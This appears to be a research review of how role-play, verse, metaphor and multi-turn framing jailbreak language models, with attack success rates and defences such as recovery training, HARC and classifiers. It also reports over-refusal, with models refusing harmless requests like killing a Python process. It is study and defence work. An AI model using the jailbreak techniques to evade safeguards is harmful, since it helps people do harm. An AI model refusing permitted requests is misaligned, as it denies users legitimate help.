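| Character | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | 58% | 46% |
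| Moral paragon | 16% | 16% |
| Flawed but good | 27% | 27% |
| Egoist | 84% | 78% |
| Villain | 86% | 84% |

Playing a saint reduced the models' harmful help by well over half. If a fictional setting led models to treat any request as harmless, this role should have increased harmful help too. The models seem to answer roughly as the character would, so the frame affects the character the model adopts more than its understanding of the request.

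### Whether a role persists

Even if a model reads each request correctly, a frame could still persist as a role the model keeps playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), working partly at Anthropic, developed a way to track this inside a model. They had three open models play 275 characters and recorded the average hidden state for each character. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the model's hidden state when answering as itself. The difference is a direction they call the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it shows how close the model is to its trained role as a helpful assistant.

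Steering the models towards the assistant end made role-play jailbreaks less effective. Without steering, the jailbreaks drew harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions asked plainly. The steered models usually engaged with the question but redirected it towards harmless advice, so refusals rose only slightly.

Lu and colleagues tested whether a role carries over by giving a model a character and an unrelated question, then asking a harmful question in the next turn. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Nobody had told the model to drop the character, so a harmful second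 answer could mean that it was still following the instruction to play that character.

Other results suggest that roles fade easily. Lu and colleagues found that models can drift away from the assistant role without any jailbreak, mainly in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message predicted much of the model's position relative to that role in its next reply ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but little of the change from its previous reply (0.10). They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before. But consecutive messages in a conversation tend to resemble each other, so their effects are hard to separate. A stronger test would check whether adding the previous position improves a prediction based on the latest message.

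In one conversation, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the role of a criminal information broker, and it answered several unethical questions. They then asked for ordinary explanations and practical advice, and its position moved back into the assistant range. When they asked another harmful question, it refused in half of the reruns. They had not told it that the role was over or that the story was false. The role influenced the model less because the conversation had become the kind that assistants usually have.

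Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, found the same tendency on a larger scale. They assigned eight fictional characters to seven models and generated conversations of more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten points and added test questions there, to measure safety at different lengths without the test questions influencing one another. At the start, models with a character answered more unsafe questions than models without one, and refused more harmless questions. As the conversations went on, the models with a character refused more of the unsafe questions and behaved more like the models without one.

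The instruction to play the character remained in the system message throughout, and every conversation fitted within the model's length limit. A frame can therefore lose influence while its text is still available, which counts against the idea that the earliest text continues to determine a model's behavior. But this doesn't show that the models revised their early reading, because nothing in the conversations contradicted the character. When the user kept asking about the character's life, the models also refused harmless questions more often, so part of the apparent gain in safety was general caution.

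The text of a frame can also influence the model again as it writes. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a role that the model rebuilds from the context with each new word, which pulls a response back towards the harmful answer after it has begun as a refusal. The paper reports that in role-play tests, 38.0% of attacks still succeeded when only the refusal signal was strengthened. Also suppressing the role's signal reduced this to 17.5%, without adding refusals of harmless requests. This was a better result for harmless requests than Chowdhury and colleagues' edits achieved. The findings also suggest that a repair made only at the start of the answer may not last.

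### Frames built over several turns

Some frames develop over a whole conversation. If a model's early replies commit it to a reading, as they seem to when instructions arrive in pieces, such conversations should produce more harmful help than single prompts do. But a longer conversation also gives an attacker more chances. In 2025 Xiaoxue Yang and others argued that multi-turn jailbreaks work about as well as repeated single-turn attempts. If they are right, little of the multi-turn advantage comes from a persisting frame.

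Repetition can achieve a lot by itself. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts are independent, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 14% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and a 5% chance gives 54%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the formula behind these figures as an illustration, but points out that real attempts may depend on one another and that success rates for single attempts, repeated attempts and conversations measure different things. *MT-JailBench* (2026) adds that one method may beat another simply because it had a larger search budget.

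The best evidence that conversations have a real advantage over single prompts comes from comparisons that allow one attempt each. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that conversations drew harmful responses more often than single prompts with the same harmful aims. However, a different system generated the single prompts, so the two sets also differed in wording.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that the success rate of attacks can grow over repeated rounds even when the target can't carry a misreading from one round to the next. Attacking models had up to 15 rounds against AI agents in 21 scenarios, and by default the agent under attack started each round afresh. Success rose from 0.0% in the first round to 7.9% by the last for a Claude Opus model, from 0.0% to 9.5% for GPT-5.4, and from 1.0% to 16.8% for a Gemini model. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would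 give about a 14% chance of at least one success, close to the Gemini result. An attacker that remembers earlier rounds can also learn from them, and the study includes a control to measure how much this adds at a fixed number of attempts.

An overall success rate can also make multi-turn attacks in general look more effective when most of the difference comes from one technique. In *APort Vault* (2026), which tested whether AI agents would make unauthorised payments, one family of attacks succeeded in 112 of 2,183 multi-turn cases and 1 of 2,184 single-turn cases. All other families combined succeeded in 18 of 32,730 multi-turn cases and 9 of 34,453 single-turn cases. The paper advises against generalising from payments to other settings, and none of these tests involved role-play.

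A researcher could isolate persistence by resending the last message of each successful conversation without the earlier turns, keeping the number of attempts equal. Replacing only the model's own replies with neutral ones, as Li and colleagues did for ordinary tasks, would show whether the model's commitments contribute to the effect or the user's story alone produces it.

### A later turn that exposes the frame

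Nothing in these safety tests rules out a frame the way "ran" rules out the first reading of the deer sentence. The story could still be genuine, and the instruction to play a role still applies. The tests therefore measure how a model weighs a frame against a request, and they provide much less evidence about whether it would abandon a frame that was shown to be false.

A test of revision needs a point where the conversation reveals that the early reading was wrong. For example, a user might ask for help with a crime novel and receive harmless advice about the plot, then in a later turn let slip that there is no novel and make a request the model would normally refuse. The control should be a conversation with the same admission and request but without the plot advice. Without that control, a refusal might come only from the suspicious admission. If the model helps more often after the full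 conversation than in the control, the story still has some influence. Testing harmless requests after the same admission would show whether the model had corrected its reading or just become wary of the user.

The same design could separate the rival explanations if the model were also playing a character. One version of the later turn would reveal that the story was a pretext but leave the character in place. Another would tell the model to stop playing the character, without mentioning the story.

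| Explanation | Story exposed, character kept | Character ended, story kept |
|---|---|---|
| The model took the request for harmless fiction | Refusal returns | Compliance continues |
| The instruction to stay in character outweighed safety | Compliance continues | Refusal returns |
| The frame leaves a trace after revision | Refusal returns only in part | Refusal returns only in part |

More than one of these may be true, and the proportions could differ between models. A separate run should ask the model directly whether the story is genuine. If the model answers correctly but still gives harmful help in the main run, that would be clear evidence of the third failure.

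The wording of the later turn would matter too, since models may react more strongly to announced changes than to implied ones. In the most realistic version of the test, the model has to infer from a passing detail that the novel doesn't exist.

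## Safety tests with metaphor and figurative language

Metaphor hides a harmful request that role-play would leave readable. The literal meaning is harmless, so a model has to infer the intended meaning before it can identify the request as harmful and refuse it. It may miss that meaning, or it may infer it and still help.

A model that completely misses the hidden meaning of a prompt seldom does harm, because it answers the literal question, and that answer is of little use to an attacker. So when a disguised request gets harmful help, the model must have worked out what the writer wanted, though possibly only after it had started answering.

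### Telling the failures apart

To help show what happened, researchers could ask the model to paraphrase the request in a separate run. They could also measure, at the end of the request, the internal signal of harmfulness that Zhao and colleagues distinguished from refusal.

| What happened | Paraphrase | Harmfulness signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning missed | Literal | Weak | Harmless answer to the literal question |
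| Meaning recovered during the answer | Correct | Weak | Harmful help, perhaps with a late warning |
| Meaning recovered early, no refusal | Correct | Strong | Harmful help |
| Meaning recovered early, refusal | Correct | Strong | Refusal that identifies the harm |
| General caution | Literal or vague | Weak | Refusal that doesn't identify the harm |

Asking a model for a paraphrase can itself prompt a new reading, as any direct question can. Researchers would also need to test harmless poems in the same style, because a model that refuses those too is probably refusing because of the style rather than because it recognises harm.

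Most published tests only sort responses into safe and unsafe. A refusal counts as safe, and so does a harmless answer from a model that misunderstood the prompt. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that a model understood the prompts.

### Harmful requests in verse

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models from nine providers on 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard safety benchmark. Another language model rewrote each prose prompt as verse, and the 25 models received both versions. They gave unsafe responses to 8.08% of the prose prompts and 43.07% of the verse prompts. They also gave unsafe responses 62% of the time to 20 poems written by hand, but that figure has no matching prose baseline.

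Three open-weight models labeled every response, and a response counted as unsafe if at least two labeled it unsafe. Human reviewers decided the uncertain cases. As a check, five people supplied 2,100 labels for 600 responses, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between these and the models' labels. Their definition of "unsafe" covers willing engagement with a harmful request as well as usable instructions, so 43% is probably higher than the share of responses that would help someone do harm.

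The effect varied enormously between providers:

| Provider | Unsafe, prose | Unsafe, verse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |

Bisconti and colleagues say that smaller models refused more often than larger ones from the same provider, perhaps because they couldn't understand the figurative language. The GPT-5 family fits this pattern: the smallest model responded unsafely to 1.5% of the verse prompts, the middle one to 3.7% and the largest to 6.1%. But OpenAI's open-weight models show the reverse (23.3% for the smaller and 8.9% for the larger), as do Meta's two Llama 4 models. Failure to understand the language may still explain the refusals in some families, and asking the small models to paraphrase the verse would test this.

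Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *from Benign import Toxic*, also report that adversarial metaphors can draw harmful responses from several advanced models.

Later results point the same way, although they come from the same research group. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) restyled harmful requests in five literary or scholarly ways and tested 31 models. Unsafe responses rose from 3.84% for the original requests to between 36.8% and 64.7%, depending on the style. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate on restyled requests, at 16.7%, while several other providers' models exceeded 65%. The restyled requests also required demanding textual analysis, so the increase can't be due to style alone. The study appeared in April 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since.

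### Why unusual style might work

The group's main explanation, which Wei and colleagues proposed for jailbreaks in general, is that the input is too unlike anything in safety training to trigger the learned refusal. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) argues that poetry is common in pretraining text but rare in the examples that teach models to refuse. If so, a model would understand poems well without having learned to apply its safety training to them.

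*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) examined why one model, Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off, responded unsafely more often to verse than to prose. The model gave unsafe responses to 10.44% of prose prompts and 46.92% of their verse counterparts. The researchers recorded how much attention it paid to different kinds of words in the prompt while it wrote its first 50 tokens. A simple classifier could use this record to tell verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Similar classifiers were only 66% accurate at predicting whether a response to verse would be unsafe, compared with 53% for always guessing "safe".

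The model therefore distinguishes verse from prose. Sorokoletova and colleagues also conclude that it processes style largely independently of harmful content, but the evidence for this is weaker. The record predicts the outcome poorly, even though a refusal is usually obvious within the first 50 tokens. It must therefore leave out a lot, and it can't show whether the model had recognised the harm.

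They also added and removed poetic devices in 30 pairs of prompts. Each change altered the safety outcome in about 16% of cases on average, and no single device was necessary or sufficient. Explicit harmful vocabulary had a more consistent effect, which suggests that the models' refusals depend partly on familiar alarming words that figurative language tends to lack. The comparison of verse with prose is complicated because the poems were also 3.3 times as long on average, and the model that wrote them was told to mask the request as well as put it in verse.

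### The "playful verse" hypothesis

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) offers an explanation closer to a garden path. It proposes that when a model first takes its task to be writing playful verse, it gives less weight to what the verse says. The poetic form would then be the frame that leads the model to commit early to a reading.

Schwarz gave three models, including GPT-4o, a poem about deleting files in bulk and asked for the program it described. All three complied in all 100 runs.

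A high success rate alone doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because an unfamiliar style could have the same effect without any early commitment. It also isn't clear that the verse mattered here. People ask how to delete files for ordinary reasons, and without a prose version of the request, we can't tell how often the models would have complied anyway. All 100 runs also used the same prompt. Writing the program could count as evidence that a model understood the poem, so the perfect scores for understanding and compliance aren't independent.

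Another of Schwarz's experiments did keep the content fixed. Three models had to decode a sentence and do nothing more. They went beyond decoding in 8% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, when the prompt presented the sentence as a riddle, but in none of 300 runs when it presented the same sentence as part of a code analysis. The frame clearly affected how the models treated the text, but the experiment didn't test whether the frame had to come first.

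Results from Galisai and colleagues suggest that a prompt doesn't have to be playful to draw unsafe responses. They tested five styles, including bureaucratic and theological prose, and even the least effective drew unsafe responses more than a third of the time. These results are still consistent with a broader version of the hypothesis, in which a model might also commit early to a serious task such as interpreting a text.

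Testing that version is awkward because a poem's style runs through the whole request and can't be moved to the end. A researcher could describe the literary task in a separate sentence, placed either before or after the poem. If models commit to an early reading, they should give more harmful help when the description comes first. If unfamiliar style is the whole explanation, the order shouldn't matter, apart from any general preference for early or late text.

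### When harmless requests sound harmful

"How do I kill a Python process?" is a garden path in the other direction. "Kill" suggests violence, and "Python" could mean a snake until "process" shows that the question is about stopping a program. "Process" is a real disambiguation point, like the one in the deer sentence. A model that keeps the first reading refuses a harmless request.

Paul Röttger and others created XSTest, the best-known test of such over-refusals, in 2023. It has 250 harmless prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 harmful ones for contrast.

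Current models answer most of the prompts in tests of this kind. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) screened six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated. In 4,518 cases, a model refused a prompt that was harmless or merely controversial. Jordan retried each case four times, and only 399 (9%) produced a clear mixture of answers and refusals.

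Over-refusal persists in specialised areas. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time when given 12 harmless prompts about biological research five times each. Framing also had a large effect on some models. Across harmless and riskier prompts, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate was 0.6% with the standard framing and 86.7% with an alternative. A high refusal rate in biology isn't necessarily a misreading, because a developer may have decided that a model should avoid certain subjects even when a request looks innocent.

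To find out what causes over-refusal, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained small models to refuse harmful requests either with a stock refusal followed by a reason or with the reason alone. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training with the stock refusal and 71% after training without it. When the reasons named the specific danger in each request, it answered 80%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 6% on two test sets.

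Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals teach a model to react to superficial cues. This fits the finding about explicit vocabulary in the poetry experiments. If refusals depend heavily on alarming words, models will answer some harmful requests that lack those words and refuse some harmless ones that contain them. A model could make either error without committing early to a reading of the prompt.

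Changing the word order could distinguish the two explanations here as well. "In Python, how do I kill a process?" gives the same information with the context first. If models refused this version less often, early commitment would be the likelier cause. If they refused both versions equally, the word "kill" would probably be causing the refusals regardless of its position.

Some evidence suggests that a model can form the right reading and still refuse. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, at the last token of each prompt. Harmful prompts and harmless ones that merely sounded harmful formed visibly separate groups at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. The distinction may fade before it can affect the response. But the deepest layers prepare the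 next word, so two prompts that will both be refused should look alike there anyway. A plot also shows only a few of the directions in which the states vary, and the groups may still differ in others.

### Clarification after a refusal

When a model refuses a harmless request, the user can explain what they meant. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Useless but Safe?*, using 398 requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose. For each request, they made a checklist of harmless information the user would want, with 18 items on average. They simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. In some, the user explained the purpose, and in others the user only complained, rephrased the request or made noncommittal remarks.

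The table gives the share of the checklist that five of the models supplied. The last two columns count everything said during the conversation.

| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the start | Conversation without clarification | Conversation with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 15.3% | 52.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 28.5% | 49.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 42.8% | 65.4% |
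| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 49.6% | 75.2% |

Clarification helped all 14 models. The share ranged from 10.5% to 37.6% in the first reply and from 37.0% to 75.2% by the end. The extra chances to supply an item in a longer conversation can't explain most of the gain, because conversations without clarification improved much less. Explaining the purpose raised the usefulness of the next reply by 16.4 points relative to the model's average, while pushing back lowered it by 7.1.

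A model that refuses at first can therefore still drop the harmful reading later. Zheng and colleagues found that a more useful first reply predicted a more useful conversation. Some of that relationship is automatic because the total for a conversation includes the first reply, so it may overstate any lasting effect of the first reading.

These requests also differ from the question about the Python process, which contains everything a model needs to understand it. Many of Zheng and colleagues' opening requests were ambiguous, so a cautious first reply was often reasonable. The clarification supplied new evidence, which the model couldn't check. Zheng and colleagues knew the purposes were harmless because people had validated them, but someone with a harmful aim could offer the same explanation.

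Models became less safe as they became more useful. For every model, the share of conversations containing a harmful reply was higher after clarification than at the first turn, by 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Zheng and colleagues cite Qwen3-Next as a model that loses a disproportionate amount of safety as it recovers usefulness, but most of that loss seems to have come from the longer conversation rather than the clarification. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, its worst reply averaged 1.5 at the first turn, 3.3 in longer conversations without clarification and 3.9 in those with it.

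## Attempts to make models revise better

If changing one thing makes a model better at revising its early reading of a prompt, that thing was probably part of the problem. A fair test also has to count the harmless requests that the change makes the model refuse, because otherwise a model that refused every request would look perfectly safe.

### The first words of an answer

Every word a model writes becomes part of the context for the next, so the opening of its answer can commit it early to a particular response. For example, if the answer opens with an agreement to help, the rest is likely to provide that help.

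Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the safety of older chatbots depended heavily on the opening words of their responses. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful responses to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers started its responses with the first few words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The safety-trained version began 96.1% of its responses to the same instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, the two versions' next-token predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than later.

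A short calculation shows why training can stop there. The probability of a harmful answer $h_1\dots h_n$ to a request $x$ is

$$P(h_1\dots h_n\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\,P(h_2\dots h_n\mid x,h_1)$$

Suppose training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model will almost never produce this answer by itself, but if anything else puts $h_1$ in place, it will finish the answer nine times out of ten.

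Qi and colleagues argue that models tend to continue a harmful answer once they have begun it because training rarely teaches them to stop. People who write training examples don't refuse halfway through a harmful answer. A model that learns from ratings of its own responses soon stops producing harmful openings, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give another explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training pushes up the score of a correct next token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Once a refusal has begun, even an untrained model can predict much of the rest, so it learns less from the later words. Their proof assumes near-certain predictions, but they describe probabilities of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary text. At 0.5, the push is still half its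 maximum, so the lack of suitable examples is probably the more important cause.

### Recovering from a bad start

Qi and colleagues then supplied the missing examples. They fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, and half of the time they placed the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its original answers. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful response when someone else had written the start of one.

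| Harmful tokens supplied | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Llama's general usefulness fell slightly. When its answers to ordinary instructions were compared with an older model's, its win rate dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%. This comparison gives little evidence of how Llama handles harmless requests that sound harmful.

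All of these starts were within the lengths used in training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer ones and found that models with recovery training refused only about 40% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. The training was also easy to undo. After 50 steps of further training on ordinary instructions, one model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%.

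Training a model to turn back from openly harmful text doesn't necessarily help it recognize a disguised harmful request. When Zhang and colleagues used an automated method to reword harmful requests, the attacks succeeded 92% of the time against the original Gemma-2-9B and 94% of the time against a version with recovery training.

Later training methods have a stronger effect on tokens further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares the log probability of each token in an unsafe answer before and after safety training. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with staged training. If these are natural logarithms, a typical token became about 27 times less likely with the baseline and about 8,000 times less likely with staged training.

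Even a model that revises its early reading may do so late. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) found that refusals tend to appear only after a sentence is finished.

### Starting a new reply partway through

Zhang and colleagues also developed a remedy that doesn't change the model's weights. Chat models process a few formatting tokens just before each reply. At regular intervals, the system inserts these tokens into the unfinished answer, as if a new reply were about to begin, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If the model refuses, the system stops the answer; otherwise, it discards the extra text and lets the answer continue. Another version skips the extra text and uses a simple classifier to look for signs of harm in the hidden states at the inserted tokens.

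The table compares several remedies on Gemma-2-9B after a harmful start of 500 tokens. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests, and the last column uses XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Remedy | Harmful answer refused or blocked | Harmless prompt refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| New reply partway through | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
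| Asking the model if its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Classifier on Gemma's hidden states | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

(The figures for harmless prompts aren't fully comparable. The first two rows count all of the model's refusals, while the others appear to count only the prompts that the added check flagged.)

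Gemma almost never switched to refusing while continuing an answer, but it usually refused when it started a new reply with the same harmful text in view. So it had the information it needed but didn't use it while continuing the answer. This resembles the failure in which a model interprets a prompt correctly but doesn't respond accordingly.

A model that recognises harm partway through its answer may have misread the original prompt and noticed the harm only from what it has written. Five hundred tokens of harmful text are much stronger evidence of harm than a request inside a story. When Zhang and colleagues plotted hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart just after the prompt and became easier to separate as the answer went on.

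### A second reading

When a prompt appears twice, a causal model has access to the whole first copy as it processes the second. In the bakery message, the model could therefore use the line about the garage when it interprets "starter" in the second copy.

Repetition often helps models with ordinary tasks. In 2025, Yaniv Leviathan and two colleagues at Google found that when models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and worsened none. It made little difference when models reasoned step by step. In the long-prompt experiment described earlier, adding a second copy of a maths problem also restored most of the accuracy that models lost when the problem was in the middle of the prompt.

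None of these tests used a misleading frame, and repetition might not help with one. The second copy repeats the frame as well as the evidence against it, and the model can still attend to the first copy's states. A useful test would compare repeating the whole prompt with repeating only the part that contradicts the frame. If repeating only that part worked better, then repeating the frame probably does some harm.

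A more thorough approach is to rewrite the conversation as one instruction, so the assistant never sees the original wording. In tests by Liu and colleagues, this raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5% to 72.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 60.8% to 81.9%. It reversed roughly 60% of the drop in each model's score from receiving the instructions in pieces. A plain summary raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6% to 54.7% and lowered its score on database tasks from 52.5% to 44.9%.

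The successful rewriter followed rules that another model had derived by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions. One published rule was to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. However, scores rose only slightly when Li and colleagues removed the model's earlier answers. Most of the benefit of rewriting therefore probably comes from putting the user's request together in one place rather than from ignoring the replies, although the two studies used different models.

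Liu and colleagues didn't test misleading frames either. Their rewriter also reads the user's opening, so a false story there could mislead it too. It might then turn the conversation into a tidy request and leave out the stray detail that would have shown the story was false.

### Removing only the mistaken part

Starting again removes a misreading, but it also discards everything the model understood correctly. The method that Morosini and colleagues use to locate a misread requirement can also be used to choose how to handle it. The system keeps the requirement if the probability of a misreading is low, drops it if the probability is high, and asks the user to confirm it if the probability is in between.

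The selective method, which chooses between keeping, checking and dropping, was tested in games of Twenty Questions where a model had to recover after a wrong guess. Averaged over four kinds of target, it needed 8.1 further interactions, compared with 12.0 for always checking, 11.1 for always dropping and 41.8 for starting again. In dialogues about bookings, where the assistant could easily ask for lost details again, starting again took only slightly more interactions than the selective method (3.2 against 2.6).

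The separate system was also better at finding mistakes than the model that had made them. Recovery took 41% fewer interactions when the separate system identified the misreadings than when Llama-3.1-8B tried to identify its own. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the original misreading may also distort the model's diagnosis. But the separate system also had the advantage of calculating probabilities over a complete list of possible targets. Asking a fresh copy of Llama to make the diagnosis without that calculation would show how much of the improvement comes from separation.

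This approach depends on the user rejecting the model's wrong guesses and answering its checks truthfully. Someone who framed a prompt to mislead the model would confirm the false reading.

### Linking recognition to refusal

The role-play experiments suggested that models often recognise harm but fail to refuse. If so, strengthening the connection between the two should help. *HARC* tests this by training models to produce the internal signals for recognising harm and refusing together.

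Before training, persona prompts weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Rewording a request weakened the harmfulness signal, and disguising it as code weakened both. While the model was writing its harmful answer, both signals returned strongly for persona prompts and reworded requests, but only partly for code.

Training measures each signal as the cosine between a hidden state and the direction associated with it. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be this value at the end of the request and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the value just before the answer. For harmful prompts, the training penalty is

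$$L=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is a target. The penalty disappears only when both signals reach it. For harmless prompts, the training penalises either signal for being positive. It applies the same rules to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, and a further term keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

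The table shows success rates averaged over four types of attack, and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same harmful and harmless examples as HARC. RepBend is an earlier method that changes a model's hidden states more broadly.

| Training | Attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless refused, Llama | Attacks, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
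| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

RepBend had the best safety result, at 1.9%, but the model refused every harmless prompt. HARC made the models safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests, which suggests that they got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones rather than more cautious. On a second set of harmless prompts, refusals rose slightly for Llama (from 7.4% to 8.1%) and fell for Qwen. Average scores on five tests of general ability hardly changed.

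The success rate of nested fiction, the attack closest to a misleading story, fell from 24.5% to 1.0% in Llama and from 63.7% to 1.0% in Qwen. Requests disguised as code, which had produced little harmfulness signal to begin with, fell less, from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. One would expect this pattern if the training mainly helps a model act on harm it already recognises.

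However, it isn't a clean test of that explanation. The penalty adds the two signals separately, so training can strengthen recognition itself as well as its connection to refusal. The low rate of false refusals may also be partly due to the term that preserves harmless answers, which ordinary fine-tuning lacked. Training the signals at just one position, in either the prompt or the answer, gave similar average protection, but using both produced the fewest false refusals.

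Anyone who can retrain the model can undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples. The researchers also didn't test attacks designed with knowledge of the method.

### Training a model to keep a safe role

Another approach gives the model a role of its own, which should be harder for a story to displace. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent an honest, kind and capable character and answer personality questionnaires as that character. They turned many of the questions into everyday situations, added 240 refusals written in the character's voice, and trained other models on the results.

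They compared this with training on a similar amount of ordinary conversation and 240 standard refusals. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after someone supplied an agreeable opening, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts each model answered in full.

| Model | Attacks, standard | Attacks, safe role | Harmless answered, standard | Harmless answered, safe role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.3% | 19.6% | 24.0% | 35.6% |
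| Gemma-2-2B | 65.1% | 23.3% | 24.4% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.6% | 16.5% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| LRC-4B | 12.7% | 5.0% | 49.6% | 48.8% |

The safe role more than halved the attack success rate in all four models. The two kinds of training gave average scores within 0.3 points of each other on nine tests of general ability. Safe-role training also reduced over-refusal, but even the most helpful of these models fully answered only about half of the harmless prompts.

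Persona-style jailbreaks test whether a model can resist a frame in the prompt, rather than whether it can recover from a forced opening to its own reply. On a set of these jailbreaks, attacks on Llama succeeded 30.1% of the time after standard training and 13.7% after safe-role training, but the type of training made almost no difference in Qwen2.5-3B (26.2% and 27.0%). Safe-role training also worked better on untrained models than on existing chatbots. After a forced opening, attacks on the chat version of Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 22.5% of the time before any extra training and 28.6% after safe-role training.

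Describing the safe character in the system prompt was less effective than training the model to adopt it. With LRC-4B, the description reduced attack success after a forced opening from 24.7% to 16.7%, while safe-role training reduced it to 5.0%. Some of that difference comes from the refusal examples, since standard training alone reduced it to 12.7%. A role described in the prompt is another frame, so a later frame can compete with it.

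### Reasoning before the answer begins

Delaying an answer may help if its first words commit the model to a particular response. In 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about how they apply before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1, which it trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The models also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules.

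Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that how often a model responds harmfully can depend heavily on whether it reasons first. They gave 200 unsafe prompts to Olmo-3-7B, a base model without chat or safety training, and supplied the first tokens of its responses. Two openings that differed only in punctuation and spacing led to harmful responses 0.2% and 42.4% of the time. In the published example, the model considered the request first after one opening and immediately gave instructions after the other.

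These openings seem to work more by association than by meaning. Wang and colleagues took a word that often introduces reasoning in Olmo's training data, replaced it with "chicken" throughout, and retrained the model. Starting the answer with "chicken" gave 2.4% accuracy on a maths test before the retraining and 37.2% after it. The opening of an answer apparently influences what kind of text the model writes next, much as a frame in a prompt does.

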